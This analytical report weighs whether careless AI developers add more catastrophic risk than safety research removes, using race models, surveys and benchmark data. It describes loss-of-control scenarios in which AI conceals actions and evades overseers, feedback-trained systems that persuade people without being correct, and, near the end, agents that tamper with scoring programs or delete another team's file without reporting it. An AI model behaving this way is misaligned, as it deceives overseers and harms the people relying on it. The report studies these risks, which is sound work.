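# Whether AI developers who ignore safety add more risk than safety research removes, and how to assess it

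## What is being compared, and how the question arose

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some build more capable systems and think the risk is negligible. Others do research meant to lower it. But such work can also raise the risk, and any way it does so is called a backfire. It may bring dangerous AI closer or make an unsafe system look safe enough to release, and an attempt to build a safe AI may itself go wrong.

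People often confuse two questions. One is whether developers who ignore safety add more risk than safety research removes. The other is whether safety research reduces risk at all, once we subtract the risk it adds by backfiring. Suppose careless development adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and safety research removes one. Careless development then adds ten times as much risk as safety research removes, but the research is still worth doing. If safety research instead adds one point, careless development is still ten times worse, but that is no reason to fund the research.

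### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer, describes two fears, that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or that they will lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that 29 governments back, defines loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, a system, conscious or not, would need the ability to get around its overseers and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage.

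Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour will result from training a modern AI system. When that behaviour conflicts with what they intended, the system is "misaligned". Sometimes this happens because the goal they reward is an imperfect stand-in for the one they want. In one experiment that the report cites, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

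The error with the misplaced coin was harmless, but the worry is that a system able to carry out long plans, conceal what it is doing and copy itself to other machines could make the same sort of error. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities but were well short of what loss of control would require. It also said that the length of task AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By September Axios was citing agents that had acted on their own in ways resembling the behavior people feared.

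Guesses about the likelihood of a catastrophe collected by Axios range from 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy) down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20% and calls all such figures gut feeling. A more systematic source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. It asked about an AI-related disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10% chance if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if progress is slow. Unlike the catastrophe defined above, this event includes disasters from which humanity recovers and excludes a loss of control in which few people die. The gap between the two figures still matters here because it means these experts think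 the pace of AI progress affects the danger, and both kinds of research can affect that pace.

### Two kinds of research that overlap

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work meant to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, whatever its actual effect. This report defines safety research by its purpose because counting only work that lowers risk would rule out by definition that safety research could backfire, which would settle the dispute in advance.

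*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, covers research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This wording allows for research that does both, and there is a good deal of it. Some of it concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Doubts about their reliability and security are a leading reason organisations hold back from using them, so the agenda describes progress there as an enabler of innovation as much as a safeguard. For example, a method that stops hidden instructions on a web page from hijacking an agent protects the user and also helps the developer sell the agent to a bank.

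Testing can also serve both safety and capabilities. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, a tester has to elicit that ability, and the previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives two reasons for the overlap. A system's safety and capability may be correlated, or developers may reuse a safety advance to make a system more suitable for deployment. A project's label is therefore a poor guide to its net effect. One has to estimate its effects on safety and on capabilities separately, because either may be large or small regardless of the other.

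### Belief and conduct

The other side of the comparison includes both dismissive researchers and careless developers. A dismissive researcher builds AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is negligible. A careless developer is an organisation that does little to prevent catastrophe, whatever it says. The first term describes a belief and the second a way of behaving, and either can occur without the other.

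A company whose staff all regard extinction as science fiction may still monitor its systems closely, because customers avoid agents they cannot trust. A company that fears catastrophe may still cut corners. Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Both lead companies that build advanced AI, which shows that people who believe in the danger may build the technology anyway, though not that either company is careless. They also face the same commercial pressure as builders who don't believe in the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects such pressure to push organisations towards spending less on safeguards when these are expensive or slow to develop.

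Some evidence suggests that developers' conduct is the bigger problem at present. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, such as cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. Preventing a catastrophe may well require methods that nobody has yet. But if developers leave working safeguards unused, there is reason to doubt that safety research will deliver the full benefit of its discoveries.

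### From a small institute to the leading companies

In its early form the dispute was about one organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It hoped to see a "Friendly AI", one whose goals fit with what humans want, before somebody else built an AI whose goals did not. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, set out the institute's reasoning as he understood it. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave roughly these steps:

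1. Within 20 to 100 years somebody may create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. It will probably try to maximise some measure of value, and humans will be unable to stop it.
3. Human values are a tiny subset of the possible ones, so unless its makers take great care the AI will in effect wipe humanity out.
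4. It is therefore crucial to work out a theory of Friendliness, which its developer could either use to build the AI directly or pass on to others who are building one.

Karnofsky thought these arguments would increase the risk if people accepted them. The computer engineer Wei Dai also opposed the plan. He had argued against it since 2004 and debated it with Yudkowsky around 2013.

The choice in the last step, whether to build or to publish, came up again on 27 October 2013, when Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to discuss MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a post-doc in biophysics there, also took part (MIRI, 2014). The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, contains early versions of most of the arguments people still have about safety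 research.

Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem and probably wouldn't, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He did not insist that MIRI build the AI itself. But he had little hope of handing a set of results to a project unconcerned with safety thirty years later, because he thought a project had to work with safety in mind from the start. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be planning to build its own Friendly AI rather than producing research that anyone could use.

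Muehlhauser explained that open research was worrying because somebody could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an ordinary, unsafe AGI. Yudkowsky added that only about 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, while the other 90% was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. If that is right, much of what a Friendly AI project learned might also help people with no interest in the goals. But Muehlhauser also expected the fastest route to AGI to be a messy combination of machine-learning methods, with an architecture quite unlike one designed for safety. In that case, developers in a hurry would have had little use for MIRI's theory. Today's leading systems did come out of machine learning, so it is doubtful that MIRI's technical results themselves did much to speed them up.

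Amodei proposed that being safe and working might go together, since many potentially dangerous AIs would have a faulty picture of the world and fail before they could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky replied that an AI must work to be safe but can work without being safe. This is a large part of why the overlap between safety and capabilities research troubles people. A safety project may need capability advances, which a capabilities project can then use without the safety work. Amodei also recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that even efforts to make science more honest might do harm by speeding up AI relative to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought this was harder to argue than the same claim about academic growth in general, about which he admitted feeling ambivalent.

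Another of Muehlhauser's reasons for technical work was to learn how AIs "worse than" an ordinary failed one are distributed around Friendly ones. Later writers call such an outcome a near miss, meaning an attempt to give AI good goals that fails slightly and turns out worse than ordinary failure.

The participants did not settle on a strategy. Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for him and his team and had to become an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone would come to know how to build a Friendly AI unless someone had known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Muehlhauser granted that it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could get there before the rest of the world. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it would be relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. Later events give some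 support to both views. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj observes that the heads of nearly all the frontier companies now call for an agreement to slow or pause development, and that the race to build superintelligent AI is on.

MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) summarises a follow-up meeting held on 16 January 2014. By then MIRI was running workshops and writing up open problems for outsiders, and the dispute was turning to whether publishing theoretical research would help careful builders more than careless ones. MIRI itself seems to have been ambivalent about publishing. In a reply to Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), someone who spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers recalls that it always aimed to solve the technical problem while building a large public field around it,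 but also that it kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. MIRI (2024) describes the organisation's later turn from technical research towards policy and international cooperation to halt AI progress.

Meanwhile, safety work had moved into companies. People with safety concerns helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wei Dai counts the first two companies' entry into the race among the harmful effects of MIRI's plan, though others dispute this. In 2012, critics had asked what would happen if safety researchers built the AI. Safety researchers now often work for the company that builds it, but someone else usually decides when to release it. The question has therefore become whether their work does more to make the product safer than to help the company build and sell the next one.

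### The positions today

Many researchers, particularly at the companies, think safety work is clearly worth its side effects. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that AGI would do no harm if nobody built it, but argues that this would mean giving up too many benefits, and looks for ways to make AGI safe while developing it. This argument is strongest if AGI will be built anyway. If a company's safety work is part of what allows it to build AGI, the comparison has to include the option of not building it.

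A more selective view is that only some kinds of safety research do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* allows that the chance of advancing dual-use capabilities could be a reason not to pursue a project, depending on the project and how much risk the actor will accept.

Others think that most safety work is harmful unless regulation restrains the developers. The physicist Max Tegmark comes close to this view. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he divides the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for restraint on the grounds that if development goes twice as fast, AI systems at any given level are available to help with safety research for half as long before stronger ones replace them. It adds that competition draws researchers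 away from safety. This shows that safety research achieves less during a race, but concluding that it does net harm requires a further premise, such as that the research reassures people who would otherwise have stopped the race.

Finally, some builders reject the case for catastrophe, which would make the comparison pointless if they were right. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write on behalf of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, and complain that those critics offer no standard argument to answer. The empirical evidence is weaker than the more confident warnings suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but treats this as a reason to continue monitoring and research. The comparison would be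 pointless only if the risk were close to zero, and weak evidence for a danger does not by itself show that.

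## Setting the baseline and writing the comparison down

Let C be the percentage points that careless developers add to the chance of catastrophe, S the percentage points that safety research removes when it works as intended, and B the percentage points that it adds by backfiring. Careless developers add more risk than safety research removes if C is greater than S − B, and safety research lowers risk if S is greater than B. Evidence that other developers are reckless cannot establish that safety research lowers risk, because that does not depend on C.

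People still use the first claim to defend the second. They often argue that if a careful project slows down to work on safety, projects that care nothing for safety will get there first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky admits he once said such things. He came to think that people who say them are frightened of losing to a rival, while a fatal mistake of their own doesn't feel quite real to them. A project can be the best one available and still kill everyone. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the analogy of cities racing to pull wooden horses through their gates when each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that wants the biggest horse inside its own walls can't justify that well by pointing to what other cities are doing.

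Other developers' recklessness matters because it is part of what will happen anyway, which an assessor has to know before judging any particular project. If any one dangerous AI system would cause catastrophe everywhere, and other developers are certain to deploy theirs, one more system adds little danger, but that does not show that the project makes things better.

A person can also consistently believe that developers are dangerous and that safety research is harmful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm on average, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models help the company turn them into products. On that view, C is large and S − B is negative, at least for work inside those companies.

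### What would happen otherwise

The baseline risk is the chance of catastrophe if nobody did the work in question, so it depends on which work is excluded. Excluding all safety research since 2000 gives the total effect of the field, while excluding one person, project or result gives a marginal effect, which is what someone choosing a job or a funder choosing a grant needs to know. One effect can be harmful while the other is beneficial. Someone might agree with Wei Dai that MIRI's plan did harm by drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race, and still think that one more safety researcher does good today, because the companies will not disappear if that person stays away. Conversely, early researchers may have found the most valuable protections and left their successors with work that mostly improves products.

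Estimating the baseline requires asking who would otherwise do the job. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, defines a person's replaceability as the degree to which the effect of their role would change if the next most likely candidate held it. In an example it takes from the career adviser Benjamin Todd, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not increased the number of lives saved by 100, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. The philosopher William MacAskill used similar reasoning to argue that many graduates would do more good by earning a lot and donating it than by competing for a job at a charity. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice* replies that this reasoning works poorly for difficult jobs that need unusual skill and motivation, because the replacement may be much less able, may have to abandon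 other valuable work, or may not exist.

The comparison should account for what replacements would have done on both sides. Capabilities researchers often say that if they didn't build the technology, somebody else would. If a replacement would do 90% as much, resigning still removes a tenth of the researcher's direct effect, and if hundreds resign together, good replacements may run out. A safety researcher with an equally good replacement also makes only a tenth of the difference that their own results suggest. Treating capabilities researchers as replaceable and safety researchers as unique requires some evidence that the two labour markets differ.

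For a whole company, the answer depends on how its rivals react. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that each choose how much computing power to put into capabilities research. Each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving early, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Its rivals may slow down a little or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every lab keeps if the industry survives.

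Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful that firms will hold back without a rule. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety advances at a fixed rate. Both risk disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If that danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves. If it is high enough, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because each firm would rather hold back than lose its future profits. Whether a rival will press ahead if one firm stops therefore depends partly on the danger. However, the firms in this model agree about how large the danger is. A company run by researchers who dismiss it would act as if it were low, and would be the most likely to press ahead.

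### One more project in the race

The simplest model of a safety-motivated newcomer has N careless projects racing to build the first AGI. Each is equally likely to finish first, only the first matters, and whichever finishes first causes a catastrophe with probability r. The baseline risk is then r, however many projects there are. Now a safety-motivated project with failure chance f joins, and it is as likely to win as any other. A careless project wins with probability N/(N + 1) and the newcomer with probability 1/(N + 1), so the risk becomes

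(Nr + f)/(N + 1).

Subtracting the baseline r gives the change in risk:

(f − r)/(N + 1).

With nine careless projects, r = 0.5 and f = 0.3, the risk falls from 50% to 48%. The newcomer has a one in ten chance of winning, and its winning would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, so the average reduction is 2 points. With 99 careless projects, the average reduction would be only 0.2 points.

Whether a project with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe is defensible depends on the baseline. If it joins nine careless projects that each have a 50% chance of failure, it lowers the overall risk from 50% to 48%. If the careless projects had only a 20% chance of failure, the same newcomer would raise the overall risk by one percentage point. Even with the 50% baseline, the reduction would disappear if the newcomer's arrival made everyone hurry and raised every project's chance of failure by 2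 percentage points. The careless projects would then fail with probability 0.52 and the newcomer with probability 0.32, so the overall risk would be (9 × 0.52 + 0.32)/10 = 0.50, the same as without the newcomer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers one estimate for checking whether a rise of 2 points is plausible. In its model, each of n teams has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − µ/(en), as long as µ is less than en. Here µ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners, and e measures how much each team minds losing to another. If nine teams give a risk of 0.5, then µ/e is 4.5, and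 a tenth team raises the risk to 1 − 4.5/10 = 0.55.

That is a rise of 5 points. Even if the newcomer kept its own failure chance at 0.3, the overall risk would be 52.5%, still higher than if it had stayed out. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is for identical teams and a team that refused to cut corners would change the others' calculations. The result reverses when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

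Gan's model gives larger effects. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan sets the hazard so that an extra lab would add nothing if every lab kept to the same pace, so the whole increase comes from labs racing harder. With these figures in the simple formula, a fourth project joining three others would lower the overall risk only if its own failure chance were below 57%, while the others' rose to 81%. A third project joining two would need a failure chance below 9%. I would not put much weight on the exact thresholds, because the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, and in Gan's model any lab can cause the catastrophe, not only the first to finish. But they suggest that a newcomer may do most to make its competitors race harder when there are few of them, which is also when it has the best chance of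 winning.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, but they find that entry by a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms may release AI too early or may delay release to learn from their rivals' experiments. If firms are waiting for this reason, a newcomer might not make any of them hurry.

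Assuming that every project is equally likely to win probably overstates the newcomer's benefit, because being careful tends to slow a project down. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race among development teams and finds that a larger group is more likely to include a team that ignores safety and therefore wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If the newcomer's chance of winning is p, it changes the risk by p(f − r), so lowering p from 10% to 2% cuts the benefit from 2 percentage points to 0.4. Such a slow project would give its rivals less reason to hurry, but they could still copy its methods. According to an article in Lawfare, AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

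The newcomer also has to be right that f is lower than r. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI first. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra incentive to go first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by r − f. This is the same difference that makes joining the race look worthwhile. The worse such a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it is willing to deploy. If each rival believes it is the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both have this incentive to hurry.

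Making an existing project careful avoids some of these problems. It changes the risk by (f − r)/N, or 2.2 points in the example, without adding a competitor. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* applies the idea to individuals, supposing that one researcher, picked at random, decides humanity's fate. With a 10% risk, and 30% of researchers careless but open to persuasion, persuading them all would remove 3 points. The post's author distrusts the model because the benefit per dollar comes out so large, and notes that research is done in groups, where a convinced researcher may be outvoted or may win over the whole team.

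### Research that any project can use

A safety group can also reduce risk without entering the race, by producing a method for others to use. If q is the chance that the first project to finish adopts the method, and g is the risk the method removes if adopted, the gain is q × g. With q = 0.4 and g = 5 points, the gain is 2 points, the same as the newcomer achieved against nine rivals. Against 99 rivals, the newcomer's benefit falls to 0.2 points, but the method's gain may still be 2 points because the formula does not include N.

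Shane Legg proposed something similar before starting DeepMind. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces a passage in which Legg argues against betting on one highly constrained project. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team made serious progress. The background research fits the formula well, and its benefit survives competition, but backing several teams might increase N and therefore competition.

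Neither q nor g is fixed. Yudkowsky's doubts about handing results to a project that had ignored safety for thirty years amount to a claim that q is low. The value of q may also fall as N grows, if the extra projects are mostly careless. Developers may respond to better safety by going faster, which reduces g. In one of Gan's calculations, safety knowledge accumulates 25% faster, which would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace. Because they race harder, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the extra racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Any risk added by a speed-up that the research itself causes must also be subtracted from the gain.

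### The argument about "N+1" projects

Commenters on the forum LessWrong had discussed much of this by early 2010, under Mitchell Porter's post *How to get that Friendly Singularity*. One objected to building a Friendly AI, arguing that a general-purpose system able to improve itself indefinitely has exactly the features its builders consider dangerous. This commenter preferred teams of people and limited software, which could work on the problem without becoming powerful enough to threaten anyone.

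A second commenter replied that one has to take other people's AGI research into account. Yudkowsky had argued that an AGI not designed to be Friendly would almost certainly be disastrous. If so, attempting a Friendly AI is more dangerous only if the attempt is more likely to fail than someone is to build an ordinary AGI. This comparison uses the right baseline, but it assumes that the attempt would determine the outcome, when a project that might lose the race changes the outcome only if it wins.

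The first commenter then supposed that N projects exist, each dangerous because it might almost succeed. A well-meaning group that starts another makes N + 1, and its good intentions might not outweigh the added risk. The second replied that as N grows, the group's own contribution to the risk shrinks, while its contribution to safer outcomes stays constant, or even grows if its work helps someone else's winning project.

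Who is right depends partly on whether only the first project matters. If every project can independently cause a catastrophe, a newcomer with any chance of causing one adds risk unless it also makes the others safer. Nine projects with a 5% chance each give a total risk of 37%, and a tenth with a 3% chance raises it to 39%. If only the first project matters, a newcomer that is safer than the rest can lower the risk, as in the earlier example.

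The second commenter's reply conflates two benefits. As N grows, the group's chance of being the one that destroys the world and its chance of being the one that builds a safe AI both shrink in proportion to 1/(N + 1). Only the benefit q × g can stay constant, and the group could provide that without building an AGI. The reply is therefore a good argument for sharing safety research but a weak one for joining the race.

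It becomes stronger if useful safety research requires building advanced systems, since a group then cannot have one without the other. Writing d for the amount by which the newcomer raises everyone's failure chance, the change in risk is roughly

(f − r)/(N + 1) + d − qg.

In the example the first term is −2 points. If d is 5 points, the group's shared research must remove at least 3 points before joining does any good.

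A related argument came up in 2013, when a discussion under *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice* turned to MIRI. One participant had said that anyone can tell a story in which an effort backfires, and that we must distinguish what is possible from what is likely on balance. A critic answered that MIRI is unlikely to build a dangerous AI only if it is unlikely that anyone can build one. The reply was that anything that makes MIRI more likely to build a disastrous AI makes someone else even more likely to build one.

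This does reduce the risk attributable to MIRI. Suppose others have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and MIRI, independently, has a 5% chance. The combined risk is 62%, so MIRI adds only 2 points, because in most of the cases where it causes a catastrophe, someone else would have caused one anyway. But MIRI would still need to remove more than 2 points of risk elsewhere to do good overall. The premise that others are more dangerous was also open to doubt. The critic thought MIRI was unusual in wanting an AI that would control the world, and if the danger came from that aim, MIRI's ability to build such a system would be little evidence of what others would do. The premise is easier to accept now that several large companies are trying to build superintelligence.

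### Whether a small field makes each researcher matter more

Some people defend safety research by comparing individual researchers. They argue that an extra person makes a large difference in safety research because so few people do it, but almost none in capabilities research because so many do. Suppose each doubling of the safety field removes s points of risk and each doubling of the capabilities field adds c points. One extra researcher in a field of n people is about 1.44/n of a doubling. If the capabilities field is 100 times larger and s equals c, an extra safety researcher removes 100 times as much risk as an extra capabilities researcher adds.

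The advantage depends mostly on the assumption that s and c are similar. If doubling capabilities research changed the risk 100 times as much as doubling safety research, the advantage would vanish. The argument also assumes that returns diminish from the start. In a very small field they may not, since newcomers need mentors, computing power and colleagues with enough influence to get their results adopted. Members of a small field may also be easy to replace, because the field may be small for lack of money for posts, with many good candidates waiting for each one.

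Even on favourable assumptions, one person has only a slight effect on the risk. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggests that doubling the cumulative effort might cut the risk by 5% to 10% of its current level. If the baseline risk is 10% and the effort so far amounts to 1,000 careers, one more career lowers the risk by between 0.7 and 1.4 in 100,000. That could still be well worth a career, given the stakes. But s, the proportional cut from a doubling, has to be net of any work that backfires. If s is negative, each additional researcher does more harm in a small field like this one than they would in a larger one.

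## Estimating the risk that developers who ignore safety add

A careless developer can add risk by building a dangerous system or by making more careful developers hurry. Suppose again that only the first project to build dangerous AI matters. Let p be the chance that a careless developer gets there first, r the chance that its system then causes a catastrophe, and f the same chance for a careful developer with no careless rivals. If careless rivals raise a careful developer's failure chance by d, the overall risk is pr + (1 − p)(f + d). It would be f if every developer were careful, so careless developers add

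C = p(r − f) + (1 − p)d.

With p = 0.2, r = 0.5, f = 0.3 and d = 0.05, C is 8 percentage points, and half of that comes from races that a careful developer wins. Nobody knows any of the four quantities at all precisely, but there is some evidence on each.

### Who dismisses the danger, and why

Surveys of researchers measure belief, which is only a rough guide to who will be careless. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about the danger from AI. Each then read one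 of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

Of these experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth seem to have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to agree with the second, so any dismissive experts are probably among the other 23%, some of whom were neutral. The share of all AI researchers who are dismissive could well be higher than in this sample, because people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply.

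Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Many participants did not know it. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. But the link between unfamiliarity and low concern was weak, though Field describes it as strong. Those who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Knowing the safety concepts had almost no relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

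Even the weak link may not be causal. People who worry about AI are more likely to read about the danger, and the sample includes safety researchers, whose work involves both. The reading test could have helped to settle this, but opinions moved only slightly towards concern after the readings, not by enough to rule out chance. That is weak evidence against Field's explanation, since a text that takes less than five minutes to read can't replace a literature, and only 87 people got past that stage.

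The sceptics' written reasons varied. Some doubted that the technology would get that far. One thought neural networks could never produce AGI, and another objected to forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph. Some thought AI systems would lack goals of their own, as they believed current language models do. Others said the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", or slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

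Unfamiliarity might explain the common belief that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Unfamiliarity does not explain the view that AGI is too far away to worry about, which had no significant correlation with knowledge of AI alignment or instrumental convergence. This view was more common among people who knew about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning. These sceptics know their own field and disagree about how fast it will move. Faster progress might persuade them where safety papers would not, and AI has progressed a good deal since the survey came out in January 2025.

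The industry participants' answers show why belief is a poor measure of carelessness. As a group, they agreed most that the risks are overstated but least that safety work slows progress and wastes time. However, 18 participants are too few to draw strong conclusions about the industry.

### How near careless developers are

Nobody keeps a record of how far careless developers lag behind the leading ones, partly because nobody agrees on who the careless ones are. There are good figures for the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer who releases such a model is not necessarily careless, but can no longer withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. The lag therefore shows how soon a new ability reaches people whom no developer supervises, including any who are careless.

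*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available proprietary model an open-weight model reaches the same score on an index of benchmark tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

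The gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public data, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Raschka points out that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

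A lag of several months makes it unlikely that an open-weight developer will be the first to build dangerous AI, so p is small for this group. But a follower can still add risk if a system is dangerous because of what it can do, since the follower's system becomes dangerous when it reaches the same level. Suppose a careful developer gets there first, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one follows some months later with a 50% chance. If nothing stops the follower, the total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, of which the careless developer adds 35 percentage points. If people use the intervening months to stop or contain the second system in four cases out of five, it adds only 7 points.

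A lead of a few months may well not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the leader might have to be many steps ahead, not just one, before its AI could overpower a rival's. The paper also argues that a long lead would be hard to keep, because AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and competitors can train their own systems on the outputs of the leading ones. The main exception is a period in which AI greatly accelerates AI research. A developer that is three months ahead when this begins might soon have far more capable AI than its rivals, even if they are still only three months behind.

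Defenders may also need more time than the lag gives them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on the delay between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model did not have to be the best in the world, because it only had to finish before users received the fix. A browser attack is far from a catastrophe, but the same comparison applies to larger dangers. A system four months behind is still a threat if the defence against it takes a year to put in place.

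### How much less safe their systems are

The difference r − f is the hardest part to estimate because nobody can observe how often a developer's systems cause a catastrophe, but researchers can measure milder misbehaviour. The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

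Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the scores that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
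| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, could plausibly have a true rate from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large for that.

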